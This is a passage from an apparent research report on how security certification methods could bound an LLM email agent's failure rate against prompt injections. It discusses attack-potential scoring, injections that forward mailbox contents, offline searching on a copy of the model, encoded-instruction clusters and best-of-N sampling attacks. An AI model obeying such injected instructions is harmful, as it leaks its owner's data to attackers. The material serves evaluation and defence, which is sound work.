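| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | 10 | 1 in 87,600 | 1 in 8.8 million | 1 in 43,800 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | 14 | 1 in 175,200 | 1 in 17.5 million | 1 in 43,800 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | 20 | Out of reach | Out of reach | 1 in 87,600 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | 25 | Out of reach | Out of reach | 1 in 175,200 |

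The time an attack takes is not enough to qualify a mechanism for AVA_VAN.4, because even an attack lasting years scores only 19. From AVA_VAN.3 upward, the developer must also provide a modular design description and source code, which a refusal lacks. In practice, therefore, only the first row matters. Even at that level, a laboratory would need several times 87,600 trials to show that the rate is low enough.

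The second column of rates shows how much the permitted failure rate depends on the attacker's speed. An attacker who writes from a hundred addresses, or to a hundred owners of the same agent, makes 6,000 tries an hour, which lowers the permitted rate by a factor of 100. The methodology counts hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as specialised equipment, worth 4 points, but one ordinary computer can operate a hundred email accounts. If an evaluator granted the 4 points anyway, the average attack would only have to last more than one month, and the limit for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 would become 1 in 4.4 million.

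The last column depends on the operator. Access counts as difficult if the attack needs it for at least a month, or 43,800 messages at 60 an hour. A month-long attack scores 10 points for access and at least 4 for time, which is enough for AVA_VAN.3. The evaluator can grant the 10 points only if a month of attempts carries some risk of detection. If nobody watches the mailbox, access counts as unlimited and scores no points. An operator who looks for repeated injections and blocks their senders would improve the rating considerably without changing the model, as long as the security target makes this monitoring a condition of use.

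The methodology also has a rating of "none" for attacks that the environment makes impossible, such as one that needs two undisturbed weeks in a building with regular patrols. Evaluators cannot use this rating for products that an attacker can reach over a network, however closely those products are monitored.

As with pass numbers, individual results can vary considerably from these averages by chance. At a failure rate of 1 in 87,600, about 11% of attackers sending 60 messages an hour would succeed within the first week.

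### Guessing codes and finding prompts

All these figures are based on an analogy between an injection and a guess. The analogy is fair if random sampling causes the failures, but weaker if some messages work much better than others.

Two agents can have the same failure rate of 1 in 87,600 but fail in different ways. Every message to agent A has that chance of success, while for agent B one message in 87,600 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who composes messages at random needs 87,600 tries on average for a first success against either agent. To get into 1,000 mailboxes, the attacker needs an average of 87.6 million tries against agent A, because each mailbox takes another 87,600. Against agent B, the attacker repeats the message that worked, so the average total is 88,599 tries, with 87,600 for the first mailbox and one for each of the others. That is about 89 tries per mailbox,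 or an hour and a half at 60 an hour.

The pass-number system resembles agent A, because learning one user's code does not help with the next user's. Agent B is closer to a factory-set password that every unit of a product shares.

The methodology partly accounts for reuse by assuming that discovering an attack produces a script that works on another copy of the product. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) goes further. This rating method from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was not yet binding when it appeared, covers devices such as tachographs, the sealed recorders that log lorry drivers' hours. The evaluator scores discovery and reuse separately, assuming that a different attacker carries out the second phase with the script, and then adds the two scores. Reusing an attack on a tachograph still takes considerable effort, because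 someone has to open a sealed box with the right tools. Reusing a prompt injection only requires sending an email, so almost the whole score would come from the discovery, which the second attacker does not have to repeat.

Failures may also cluster around particular techniques. Suppose messages with encoded instructions make up 1% of the test messages and account for all of an agent's failures. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 87,600, but the rate for encoded instructions is 1 in 876. An attacker who tries only that technique succeeds after about 15 hours on average, which scores 0 points for time. An adaptive attacker has every reason to look for such clusters. How strongly real failures cluster has to be measured, and an average over all test messages cannot show it.

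The limit of 60 tries an hour is also doubtful. In the pass-number example, every guess has to go through a terminal that enforces the lock. Someone attacking the email agent may be able to subscribe to the same product, or run a copy of the same model, and search there, where a limit on the victim's incoming mail doesn't slow them down. At ten tries a second, 87,600 tries take less than two and a half hours, after which the attacker sends the victim a single message. The methodology recognises attacks of this kind, which need considerable effort offline but only brief access to the product.

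Finally, an evaluator can count the possible pass numbers from the rules in the design documents, and anyone can check the figure of 5,026. A refusal allows no such count, so p depends on the choice of test messages. This dependence is harder to accept because of the rule about worst cases. For pass numbers, the evaluator assumes that users choose the shortest code the system permits. If the evaluator applies the rule the same way to the email agent, the relevant messages are the best an attacker could write, and a failure rate on typical injections is little evidence of how the agent would handle them.

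Passwords are not perfectly random either, since people choose birthdays and reuse old codes. The methodology warns that such habits affect how an attacker searches, yet its example treats all 5,026 codes as equally likely, so evaluators evidently tolerate some idealisation. But a predictable code endangers one account, and the administrator can have it changed the same day, whereas a weakness in a model's refusals affects everyone who runs that version and may take retraining to remove.

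### Why one cheap attack is enough

The average rate also matters less than it seems because one successful attack can be enough to fail a product. Under the Common Criteria methodology, the evaluator lists the possible attack scenarios, scores each one, and runs penetration tests where the theoretical score needs confirmation. The evaluator then sets aside the scenarios that failed and compares each successful one with the claimed level. If any of them contradicts that level, the whole vulnerability assessment fails. In the methodology's example, a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 fails because an attack worth 21 points succeeds and that level requires 25.

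In symbols, if A is the set of successful attacks and s(a) is the score of attack a, a product meets a level that requires t points only if

min s(a) ≥ t, taken over all a in A.

Suppose the laboratory finds three injections that work on the email agent. An expert needed a month to develop the first, which scores 6 + 4 = 10. A proficient tester found the second in two weeks, for 3 + 2 = 5. The third is on a public website and anyone can paste it into an email, so it scores 0. The agent fails every level, including AVA_VAN.1, even if it refused 99.999% of the other messages. If the laboratory had found only the first injection, the agent could have passed AVA_VAN.1 or 2 with a residual vulnerability.

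The rule is sensible, since a real attacker would also use the website. Under the same rule, a router that blocks a million malformed packets fails if one published exploit gets through. A low failure rate is therefore not enough to earn a pass. It can show that blind guessing takes a lot of effort, but the evaluator's list includes other scenarios.

Evaluators do have some discretion. The methodology leaves "unlikely chance occurrences" out of its tables but lets an evaluator cite them to justify a different rating. An injection that works once in a million attempts might justify a better rating for the product. One that works once in a thousand should not, because an attacker who repeats it 60 times an hour succeeds after about 17 hours on average. Evaluators can also use their discretion against the product, since several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating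 together if one makes another easier to use. For example, an injection that reveals the agent's system prompt might help an attacker write the one that forwards the bank letters.

The level also affects how widely evaluators search for known attacks. Under the methodology, evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and 2 are expected to draw on security mailing lists and vulnerability bulletins, but not on detailed academic research. From AVA_VAN.3 upward, they also search conference papers and university theses. At the two levels a refusal could realistically reach, evaluators might therefore miss an injection technique described only in a conference paper.

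The effort needed to find a working injection is a better basis for rating a refusal than the average failure rate. The score is exactly 10 if an expert needs between two weeks and a month, but only 8, which fails, if the expert succeeds within two weeks. A laboratory could estimate this effort by giving skilled testers a fixed amount of time and recording when they first succeed. This would measure how hard the bad set is to find and would fit the existing tables without a new kind of requirement.

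But such a score can drop from 10 points to 0 once somebody publishes the expert's injection, because a layman can then repeat it in minutes. ENISA has a rule for a similar situation, where a newly invented attack also works on other products. Once the certification body decides that the development phase has ended, evaluators may no longer award points for the time and expertise spent developing the attack. An attack on a tachograph would still score points after that for the work of opening the box, but an injection would score almost none.

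## Statistical tests in cryptographic and biometric certification

The pass-number calculation in the Common Criteria methodology works because anyone can count the possible codes. Two other kinds of certification accept statistical evidence where no such count exists. FIPS 140-3 laboratories measure the hardware that produces random numbers, and biometric laboratories measure how often a fingerprint or face reader lets in the wrong person. Both use a sample to infer how the product will behave in other cases, as a laboratory would have to do with the email agent.

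### Security levels and known answers

FIPS 140-3 contains few technical requirements of its own. As the Federal Register (2019) announced, it applies two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. A cryptographic module earns one of four security levels, which mostly grade physical protection and operator login:

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms, correctly implemented, on ordinary equipment. A software library can reach it.
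- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and operators log in under a role.
- Level 3 requires the module to erase its keys when someone opens the case, and to identify each operator individually.
- Level 4 requires the module to detect intrusion from any side and to withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages.

None of the levels sets a permitted failure rate for the algorithms. A laboratory sends test inputs to the module and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The module also runs *known-answer tests* on itself, in which it encrypts a fixed input under a fixed key and compares the result with a stored answer. If the two differ, the module stops all cryptographic work.

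A known-answer test for a refusal would be easy to write. At start-up, the software would show the email agent a fixed injected message and check that the agent declines to follow it. This could catch a missing classifier or the wrong weights file, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the agent would respond to other messages.

Even for encryption, a right answer only shows that the module follows the specification. 808bits' personal blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists Dual_EC_DRBG among the flaws that validated modules contained. NIST had approved this random number generator, and modules that correctly implemented it passed their tests, even though whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable.

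A certificate can state some of these limits itself, so a buyer can see them without opening the longer documents. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page that the agency still updates, shows a current Level 1 certificate for a cryptographic library in the Go programming language. The certificate expires in November 2031 and includes a caveat that it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module.

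### Measuring a noise source

A random number cannot be checked against a known answer, so NIST handles randomness separately, in Special Publication 800-90B. An *entropy source* starts with a *noise source*, a physical process such as electronic noise or small variations in timing. The maker must argue that this process is unpredictable before any statistical results count. Kelsey's presentation on the second draft lists the required documents, including a full description of how the source works and a justification for why it has entropy.

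The measure of unpredictability is *min-entropy*. If p is the probability of the most likely value of a sample, the min-entropy per sample is

H = −log₂ p.

A fair coin flip has one bit of min-entropy. A source whose most likely value comes up 71% of the time has about half a bit per sample, so a generator that needs 256 bits has to collect at least 512 samples.

The laboratory needs at least 1,000,000 consecutive raw samples from the noise source. It also needs 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts, because some sources produce similar sequences every time they power up. It then runs a set of estimators, each of which tests for a different kind of predictability, and keeps the lowest result.

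The simplest estimator counts the most common value and allows for sampling error. In NIST's worked example, 40% of 20 samples share one value. That proportion alone would give 1.32 bits per sample, but the estimator uses the upper end of its 99% confidence interval, about 68%, which gives roughly 0.55 bits. With a million samples and the same 40%, the allowance is almost zero and the estimate is about 1.32 bits.

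The maker also submits its own estimate for the source. Test results can lower the figure the laboratory credits but can't raise it above the maker's estimate, because statistics can't tell a physical source from a good imitation. A program that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a fixed key produces output that looks random to every estimator, yet anyone with the key can predict all of it. Hall (2021), in *SP 800-90B Entropy Source Validation Workshop*, describes the estimate as support for the maker's claim and notes that the methods rest on statistical assumptions.

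NIST's *Random Number Generation Standards* (2026) compares the American rules with Germany's, AIS 20/31. For physical sources, the German rules rely more heavily on a *stochastic model*, a mathematical description of how the hardware produces its randomness. Both sets of rules call for an explanation of the source as well as test data. The email agent's maker could supply millions of test results but no comparable explanation of the agent.

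The entropy requirements are also hard to meet in practice. Patel reports that the noise source is often in licensed silicon that the product's maker can't document and the supplier refuses to. Some devices have no supported way to release raw noise or lack the storage for the required sample, so evaluators write scripts that move the data off the device in pieces. On a virtual machine, the maker may be unable to find out where the randomness physically comes from. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model has much the same problem, because it can test the model's refusals but has no access to the training that produced them.

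The tests can also be wrong. *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments*, a critique from the testing company UL, found that working sources failed one check on the restart data far more often than intended, with a theoretical failure rate of nearly 100% for some. A source that fails this check gets no entropy credit. Anyone designing a statistical test for refusals would need to try it on products of known quality before making a certificate depend on it.

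### Tests that keep running

A noise source can break after the laboratory has finished with it, so SP 800-90B also requires *health tests* that run continuously in the product. The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row. The cutoff follows from the claimed min-entropy. After any given sample, the chance that the next C − 1 samples all repeat it is at most

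p^(C−1) = 2^(−H(C−1)).

The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability α and solves for the smallest whole number that keeps the chance at or below it:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉.

With α = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and H = 0.5, this gives C = 1 + 20/0.5 = 41. The cutoff falls to 21 for a claimed entropy of one bit per sample and to 4 for eight bits, because repeated values are less likely when each sample has more entropy.

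A second test, the adaptive proportion test, counts how often one value recurs within a window of 512 or 1,024 samples. It detects a source that has become heavily biased without getting completely stuck.

Hill, in *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, notes that a designer can set a single false-alarm rate, but the chance of detecting a fault depends on how the source fails. A source stuck on one value triggers the alarm by the 41st sample, but one that settles into 0, 1, 0, 1 never triggers it, even though its output is perfectly predictable. The adaptive proportion test also misses this fault, because each value makes up exactly half of the window. The designer has to know from the hardware whether such a fault is plausible and, if it is, add a test for it.

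Testing the alarm is awkward because the laboratory has to make the noise source fail. Patel writes that evaluators often rely on a special build or debugging hook from the manufacturer, so the software they test differs slightly from what customers get. Self-tests can also weaken a product. 808bits recounts how FIPS self-tests caused a flaw in a certified YubiKey, a small hardware key for logging in, making it less secure than the consumer model.

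An operator could test refusals in a similar way, by putting known injections in the agent's mail and checking whether it obeys them. If the claimed failure rate is 1 in 1,024 and failures are independent, the probability that the agent obeys two in a row is 2⁻²⁰, as in the example above. Two failures in a row would therefore be good grounds for shutting the agent down. The test would detect a disabled classifier or a model change that weakened refusals, but it would miss a new kind of injection for the same reason that the repetition count misses 0, 1, 0, 1.

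### Leakage tests and the state of the rules

ISO/IEC 17825 specifies statistical tests for whether a device leaks secret information. A chip's power consumption, radio emissions or timing may depend on the secret it is processing, and the Minerva attack used such a leak to recover signing keys. The laboratory records one set of measurements while the device processes a fixed input and another while the inputs vary at random. A t-test compares the two averages, and the device fails if they differ by more than chance would explain. A pass means only that the test found no difference with that number of measurements, and an attacker who collects more might still find one.

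Encryption Consulting, a vendor of encryption services, says that FIPS 140-3 added testing against such non-invasive attacks at the higher security levels. The Go library's certificate lists this testing as not applicable.

The current text of SP 800-90B dates from January 2018. NIST keeps a list of potential corrections, including one from May 2025 that would change the estimate in the 20-sample example from 0.5363 to 0.5518 bits. The remaining certificates for FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, moved to historical status on September 21, 2026, according to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026). NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says that agencies may still buy and use modules with these certificates for existing systems.

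Replacements arrive slowly. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 records in a collection of FIPS 140-3 validations in December 2026. The widely used OpenSSL library released new algorithms in April 2025, and the module containing them received its certificate about 19 months later.

### Error rates as requirements

A fingerprint reader resembles the email agent more closely than a noise source does. Any single test is easy to judge, because the tester knows whose finger is on the sensor, but nobody can write down in advance which fingers the reader will confuse. Biometric standards describe its errors with three rates:

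- The *false accept rate* (FAR) is the share of attempts by the wrong person that the reader accepts.
- The *false reject rate* (FRR) is the share of attempts by the right person that it rejects.
- The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) is the share of attempts with a fake, such as a gelatin finger or a printed photo, that it accepts. Testers calculate it separately for each *species*, meaning all fakes made by one method.

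The FAR covers only impostors who present their own finger. According to the rules of one certification programme, it gives no information about attackers who make more of an effort. For the email agent, the corresponding figure would be the failure rate on messages that nobody had designed to get through.

Under the Common Criteria, the Biometrics iTC, a technical community that writes requirements for biometric products, maintains a protection profile module for biometric login. A profile module adds requirements to a broader profile, such as one for mobile phones. This one puts the error rates into the functional requirement. The reader shall verify users with a false accept rate no higher than one stated value and a false reject rate no higher than another. If it lets in a stranger during the evaluation, it can still meet its security target, whereas a single forwarded bank letter would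 contradict the draft requirement for the email agent. That requirement could take the same form:

> The agent shall follow injected instructions to send out mailbox content in at most [value] of trials, and shall decline at most [value] of the owner's legitimate requests, when tested on [named test set].

The second value is necessary because an agent that refuses every request never obeys an injection. Biometric testers prevent similar manipulation by fixing the reader's threshold before the test and measuring both error rates at that setting, so a manufacturer can't report the false accept rate from a strict setting alongside the false reject rate from a lenient one.

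The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 covers tests of biometric recognition errors, including how to choose test subjects, calculate error rates and report uncertainty. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests of attacks with fakes. ISO/IEC 19989 fits both kinds of test into a Common Criteria evaluation, with one part on recognition performance and another on the detection of fakes. None of the three specifies how well a reader must perform. Profile authors, makers and certification programmes decide that.

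### What the FIDO programme demands

The FIDO Alliance is the industry association behind passkeys, a replacement for passwords. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets these thresholds for fingerprint readers and similar components:

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test subjects for FAR and FRR | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate | Below 1% | Below 0.01% | Below 1% | Below 0.01% |
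| False reject rate | Below 7% | Below 5% | Below 7% | Below 5% |
| IAPAR for each species | At most 15% | At most 15% | At most 7% | At most 7% |

For the first two rates, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the threshold. The laboratory can test for a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a crew of 245 people because it stores everyone's samples and compares them with everyone else's, which yields 29,890 different pairs of people. A maker seeking BioLevel 1 or 2, where the laboratory tests only 25 people, must also document a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better from its own data. The laboratory then checks that its own results are consistent with the maker's figure.

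To test resistance to fakes, the laboratory chooses 14 species of fake and makes one of each for each of 15 people. It tries every fake ten times, for a total of 2,100 attempts, or 150 per species. For each species, at most 10 attempts may succeed under the stricter threshold and 22 under the looser one. These limits include no allowance for chance. A fingerprint reader from the Taiwanese company Elan reached Level 2 with no false accepts, 3.6% false rejects and fewer than 1% successful attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*.

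The separate limit for each species matters because an average can hide one species that nearly always succeeds. A biometric reader that stopped 13 species completely and accepted the fourteenth every time would have an average acceptance rate of about 7%, but it would fail because of the fourteenth. Refusals have the same problem, since one technique may account for nearly all the failures. FIDO's programme for checking faces against identity documents limits the success rate to 7% for each species and 4% over all species, or 84 successes in 2,100 attempts.

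FIDO sorts attack species into three levels of difficulty, using factors from Common Criteria attack ratings. Level A attacks require less than a day and no expertise, such as holding up a printed photo. Level B attacks require up to a week and some skill, such as casting a finger in gelatin. Level C includes silicone masks and other work by experts. Laboratories test six species from Level A, eight from Level B, and none from Level C. Four of the Level B species must be tailored to the tested product's technology, so the attacks are partly adaptive.

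This approach is hard to reconcile with ordinary security evaluation. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Andrew Hughes, a member of the ISO committee writing the standard, contrasts the statistics of biometric testing with the question asked in IT security, "did I get in or not?" A fingerprint reader that accepts ten gelatin fingers out of 150 can earn FIDO's stricter certificate. In a Common Criteria vulnerability analysis, accepting one such finger could be enough to fail the reader if the attack was cheap and the evaluator could repeat it.

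### Four conditions

The evidence from noise sources and biometric readers is acceptable largely because of four conditions, which refusals meet to differing degrees:

| Condition | Noise source | Biometric reader | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of why failures occur | Yes, from the physics | Partly | Only for random sampling |
| A defined test population | The source's own output | People, with quotas for age and gender | For the owner's requests, but not for attacks |
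| A bounded set of attack types | The entropy estimate assumes no attacker | 14 species, up to a stated effort | Only as a dated list of techniques |
| A limit on attempts | An alarm interrupts use | Typically five, then a PIN | On the victim's agent, but not on a copy |

The failure model is strongest for noise sources. Engineers can explain why the next sample is unpredictable, which is a reason to expect the next million samples to resemble the last million. The model is weaker for biometrics. A false accept is mostly a coincidence between two people's features, so a stranger who matches one phone's owner gains no advantage on the next phone. Fakes are harder to predict, but they have to imitate skin with some other material, and a sensor can check for the difference. For a language model's refusals, the failure model explains only the randomness of sampling, not why one wording gets past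 them and another doesn't.

FIDO sets quotas for its test population. Three adult age groups each make up 25–40% of the subjects, and men and women each make up 40–60%. A laboratory could sample the owner's legitimate requests to an email agent in a similar way and measure wrongful refusals about as soundly as biometric false rejects. Injected messages have no such natural population, so a profile would have to prescribe a test set.

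A list of injection techniques could serve the same purpose as FIDO's list of species, but its entries would be less uniform, since a species of fake finger is one recipe applied to different people's prints. Secrecy also matters more for injections. FIDO requires laboratories to give makers the recipes "well in advance of testing". A maker who learns that the test will include gelatin probably has to build a sensor that recognises gelatin, which will also help customers, but training a model on the test messages might help them very little.

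The limit on attempts explains how a certificate can tolerate such high attack rates. A FIDO device might allow five tries before it asks for a PIN. If a fake works 7% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. If it works 15% of the time, the chance is about 56%. That is a high risk for the owner of a stolen phone, but the thief also needs a usable print. For a stranger with no fake and a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, five tries give a chance of only about 1 in 2,000.

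An operator can also limit attempts on the email agent, but not on an attacker's own copy of it. Someone attacking a phone can likewise practise on another one, and FIDO assumes that buying a sample of the product is trivial. But that practice only teaches the attacker a method, which still requires the victim's fingerprint and phone, whereas an injection developed on a copy of the agent is ready to send.

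A refusal therefore satisfies one condition, but only for the owner's own requests, which are half of what has to be measured. An operator can partly satisfy a second, the limit on attempts. The other two conditions are largely unmet. Tests with biometric fakes are the closest precedent, because they also lack a strong failure model and still lead to certificates. They support only a narrow claim about the failure rate for each named technique, up to a stated level of effort. A certificate for refusals could be based on the same kind of claim.

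### When attacks outrun the tests

One objection to this precedent is that biometric testing itself has trouble keeping up with attackers. Schuckers (2025) concludes in a set of slides that algorithms for detecting fakes are improving but the problem is still unsolved. The larger gap is in attacks that bypass the camera. In a *biometric injection attack*, which is unrelated to prompt injection, the attacker feeds a forged video directly into the software as if the camera had recorded it. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, industry specialist Allgrove calls the detection of physical fakes "fairly mature", while the article describes injection as the industry's main fear in 2026.

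FIDO's tests don't cover injection attacks. In the programme for remote face checks, the maker must document its protections against injection, and the laboratory reads the documents. A product could therefore hold a current certificate even if nobody had tested it against the attack its customers fear most. An international standard is being developed, but ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the first working draft only in April 2025, and Hughes expected the whole project to take three years.

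In practice, certification need not wait for a finished standard. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that a European standard for identity checks, ETSI EN 119 461, already requires makers to test for injection attacks and document the results. FIDO has also revised its own rules repeatedly. In 2018 a product could be certified even if a few types of fake succeeded in almost half of their attempts. By 2021 the limits were 15% and 7% for every type, and in 2023 FIDO extended the rules to cover deepfake videos played to the camera on a screen.

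The reply is only partly convincing, because customers faced injected video for years while laboratories tested photos and masks. Still, buyers knew which attacks the laboratory had tried, and the programme could add others without changing its method. Tests of refusals should be easier to extend, because a new prompt injection is text that a laboratory can try the day it appears, whereas fake fingers have to be cast for 15 people. The slow part in biometrics has been getting laboratories and makers to agree on a common test, and there is little reason to expect faster agreement for text.

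## How many tests it takes to bound a refusal failure rate

FIDO's laboratories need only 2,100 attempts because the programme allows fakes to work 7% of the time. To reach the lowest levels on the Common Criteria's attack tables, the email agent would have to obey fewer than 1 in 87,600 injected messages. If it refused all 2,100 messages in a test of FIDO's size, the laboratory could conclude only that the agent's failure rate was probably below 1 in 700.

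### From zero failures to a bound

Suppose a laboratory draws n messages independently from a distribution D, and the agent refuses every one. If its refusal failure rate is R, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − R)ⁿ. The laboratory can rule out any R that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 refusals and no failures, the 95% upper bound is 0.03%. To get the bound down to 1 in 87,600, the laboratory needs about 3 × 87,600 tests, or 263,000, without a single failure.

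An agent that just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test, because it obeys three of the 263,000 messages on average. An agent needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 379,000 to have an even chance of obeying none of them, and about 1 in 5.1 million to have a 95% chance.

When failures do occur, the exact bound comes from the binomial distribution. With k failures in n tests, the *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound is the value of R that solves

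Σ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer, and setting k = 0 gives the rule of three again. One failure raises the number of tests needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 87,600 from 263,000 to about 416,000. Two failures raise it to 552,000, and ten raise it to almost 1.5 million.

Many evaluations use a simpler error bar based on the normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When failures are rare, it is unreliable in much larger tests too, because its width depends on the observed failure rate. If the agent fails none of the tests, the error bar has zero width, whether the laboratory ran 20 tests or 20,000.

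The laboratory also has to report every run. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 87,600 has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test by luck. If its maker can commission 14 runs and submit the best one, the chance rises to about 51%.

### Messages that resemble one another

To get 10,000 injections, most laboratories would probably write 200 templates and make 50 variants of each by changing the sender, the language or the pretext. Messages from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so the fiftieth variant adds less information than the first.

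Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two messages from the same family. It is 0 if one result is no guide to the other, and 1 if the two always agree. With families of m messages, the effective number of independent tests is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 200 families of 50 messages and a correlation of 0.2, n_eff is 10,000 / 10.8, or about 926. The upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.03% to 0.32%, and a bound of 1 in 87,600 would take 2.8 million messages. Adding variants to the existing families hardly helps, because with 200 families and the same correlation, n_eff can never exceed 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. To reach the 1 in 87,600 bound, the laboratory needs more families, about 57,000 at 50 messages each.

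The formula comes from the theory of variances, so combining it with the rule of three gives only an approximate bound. The exact bound depends on how failure rates differ between families. It is about 0.14% if the rates follow a smooth Beta distribution, and about 0.30% if most families never fail and a few fail a fifth of the time. The figure of 0.32% is therefore somewhat cautious, but even 0.14% is more than four times the bound for independent tests.

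Correlations of this size are plausible. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that accounting for clustering can more than triple error bars. In the example above they grow by a factor of 3.3. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, a single value that would have been hard to guess in advance, the fraction 2/7, appeared in about 82% of the failures of a small OpenAI model.

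If a test run has no failures, the laboratory can't tell from it whether failures cluster, so it has to take the correlation ρ from earlier versions of the model or from other models.

### The same average, different risks

Agents A and B had the same average failure rate, but every message had an equal small chance of working against A, while a few messages always worked against B and the others never did. If the average is 1% and an attacker picks a message at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, against agent A, but still 1% against agent B.

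Real models fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of failure rates across harmful requests with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters α and β set its average and shape. In the table, the second and third rows apply their model to two invented systems. All four systems have the same average:

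| How the 1% is spread over prompts | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 50% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A laboratory that sends each prompt once can't tell these systems apart. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single try can miss. The study gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no special wording to defeat refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With random sampling and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, and Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3% to 18%.

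The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that a method which makes small random changes to a prompt did worse than a more sophisticated attack on GPT-4.1-mini when each had one try, but overtook it by the fifteenth. Their Beta model lets a laboratory estimate the success rate after many tries without running them all. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The fitted parameters apply only to the requests and attack tested.

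A certificate should therefore report the average R(D) together with the repeated-try rate

R_N(D) = E[1 − (1 − p(x))ᴺ], with x drawn from D,

where p(x) is the chance that message x succeeds on one try, and N is the number of tries the operator allows before blocking a sender. The average alone would hide the weakness of agent A. The repeated-try rate alone would flatter agent B, since an attacker who sends it 100 different prompts instead of one prompt 100 times again has a 63% chance of success.

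### Errors by the judge

Evaluators have to decide whether each of the 263,000 responses was a refusal. For the email agent, a program can check whether the bank letters left the mailbox. Harmful answers in free text are harder to recognise, so evaluators usually leave the decision to another language model, called the *judge*.

Suppose the judge flags a share s of the real failures and correctly clears a share c of the refusals. The share of responses it flags is then, on average,

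F = sR + (1 − c)(1 − R), so R = (F + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the judge's two error rates from responses that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the limited number of those responses.

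For rare failures, the correction is large and hard to make precisely. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time and the judge has s = 95% and c = 99%, the judge flags about 1.1% of responses, eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of these are false alarms. The formula recovers 0.1% if c is known exactly. If the laboratory estimated c from 1,000 labelled refusals, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the rate itself. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a weaker judge, about 200 labelled responses gave an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for comparing chatbots, but it can't show whether an agent meets a target of 1 in 87,600.

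For a certificate, it is better to have people read every response the judge flags, which is about 110 in 10,000 tests with the judge above. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If the reviewers confirm no failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). With a judge that catches 80% of failures (s = 0.8), the required number of tests rises from 263,000 to about 329,000.

The laboratory still has to know s, and a model that rarely fails produces few real failures to measure it on. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the labelled set and the test set differ, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the two sets of responses can introduce a bias that the paper's own diagnostic checks would miss. This is a danger with attacks, because an odd wording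 that gets past the model may also confuse the judge.

### Forecasting rare failures from fewer tests

Several groups have tried to estimate rare failure rates without running hundreds of thousands of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a refused request still has some probability p of succeeding on another try. They measure p for each request in a small sample and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ increases. They fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to predict the highest p in a much larger set of requests.

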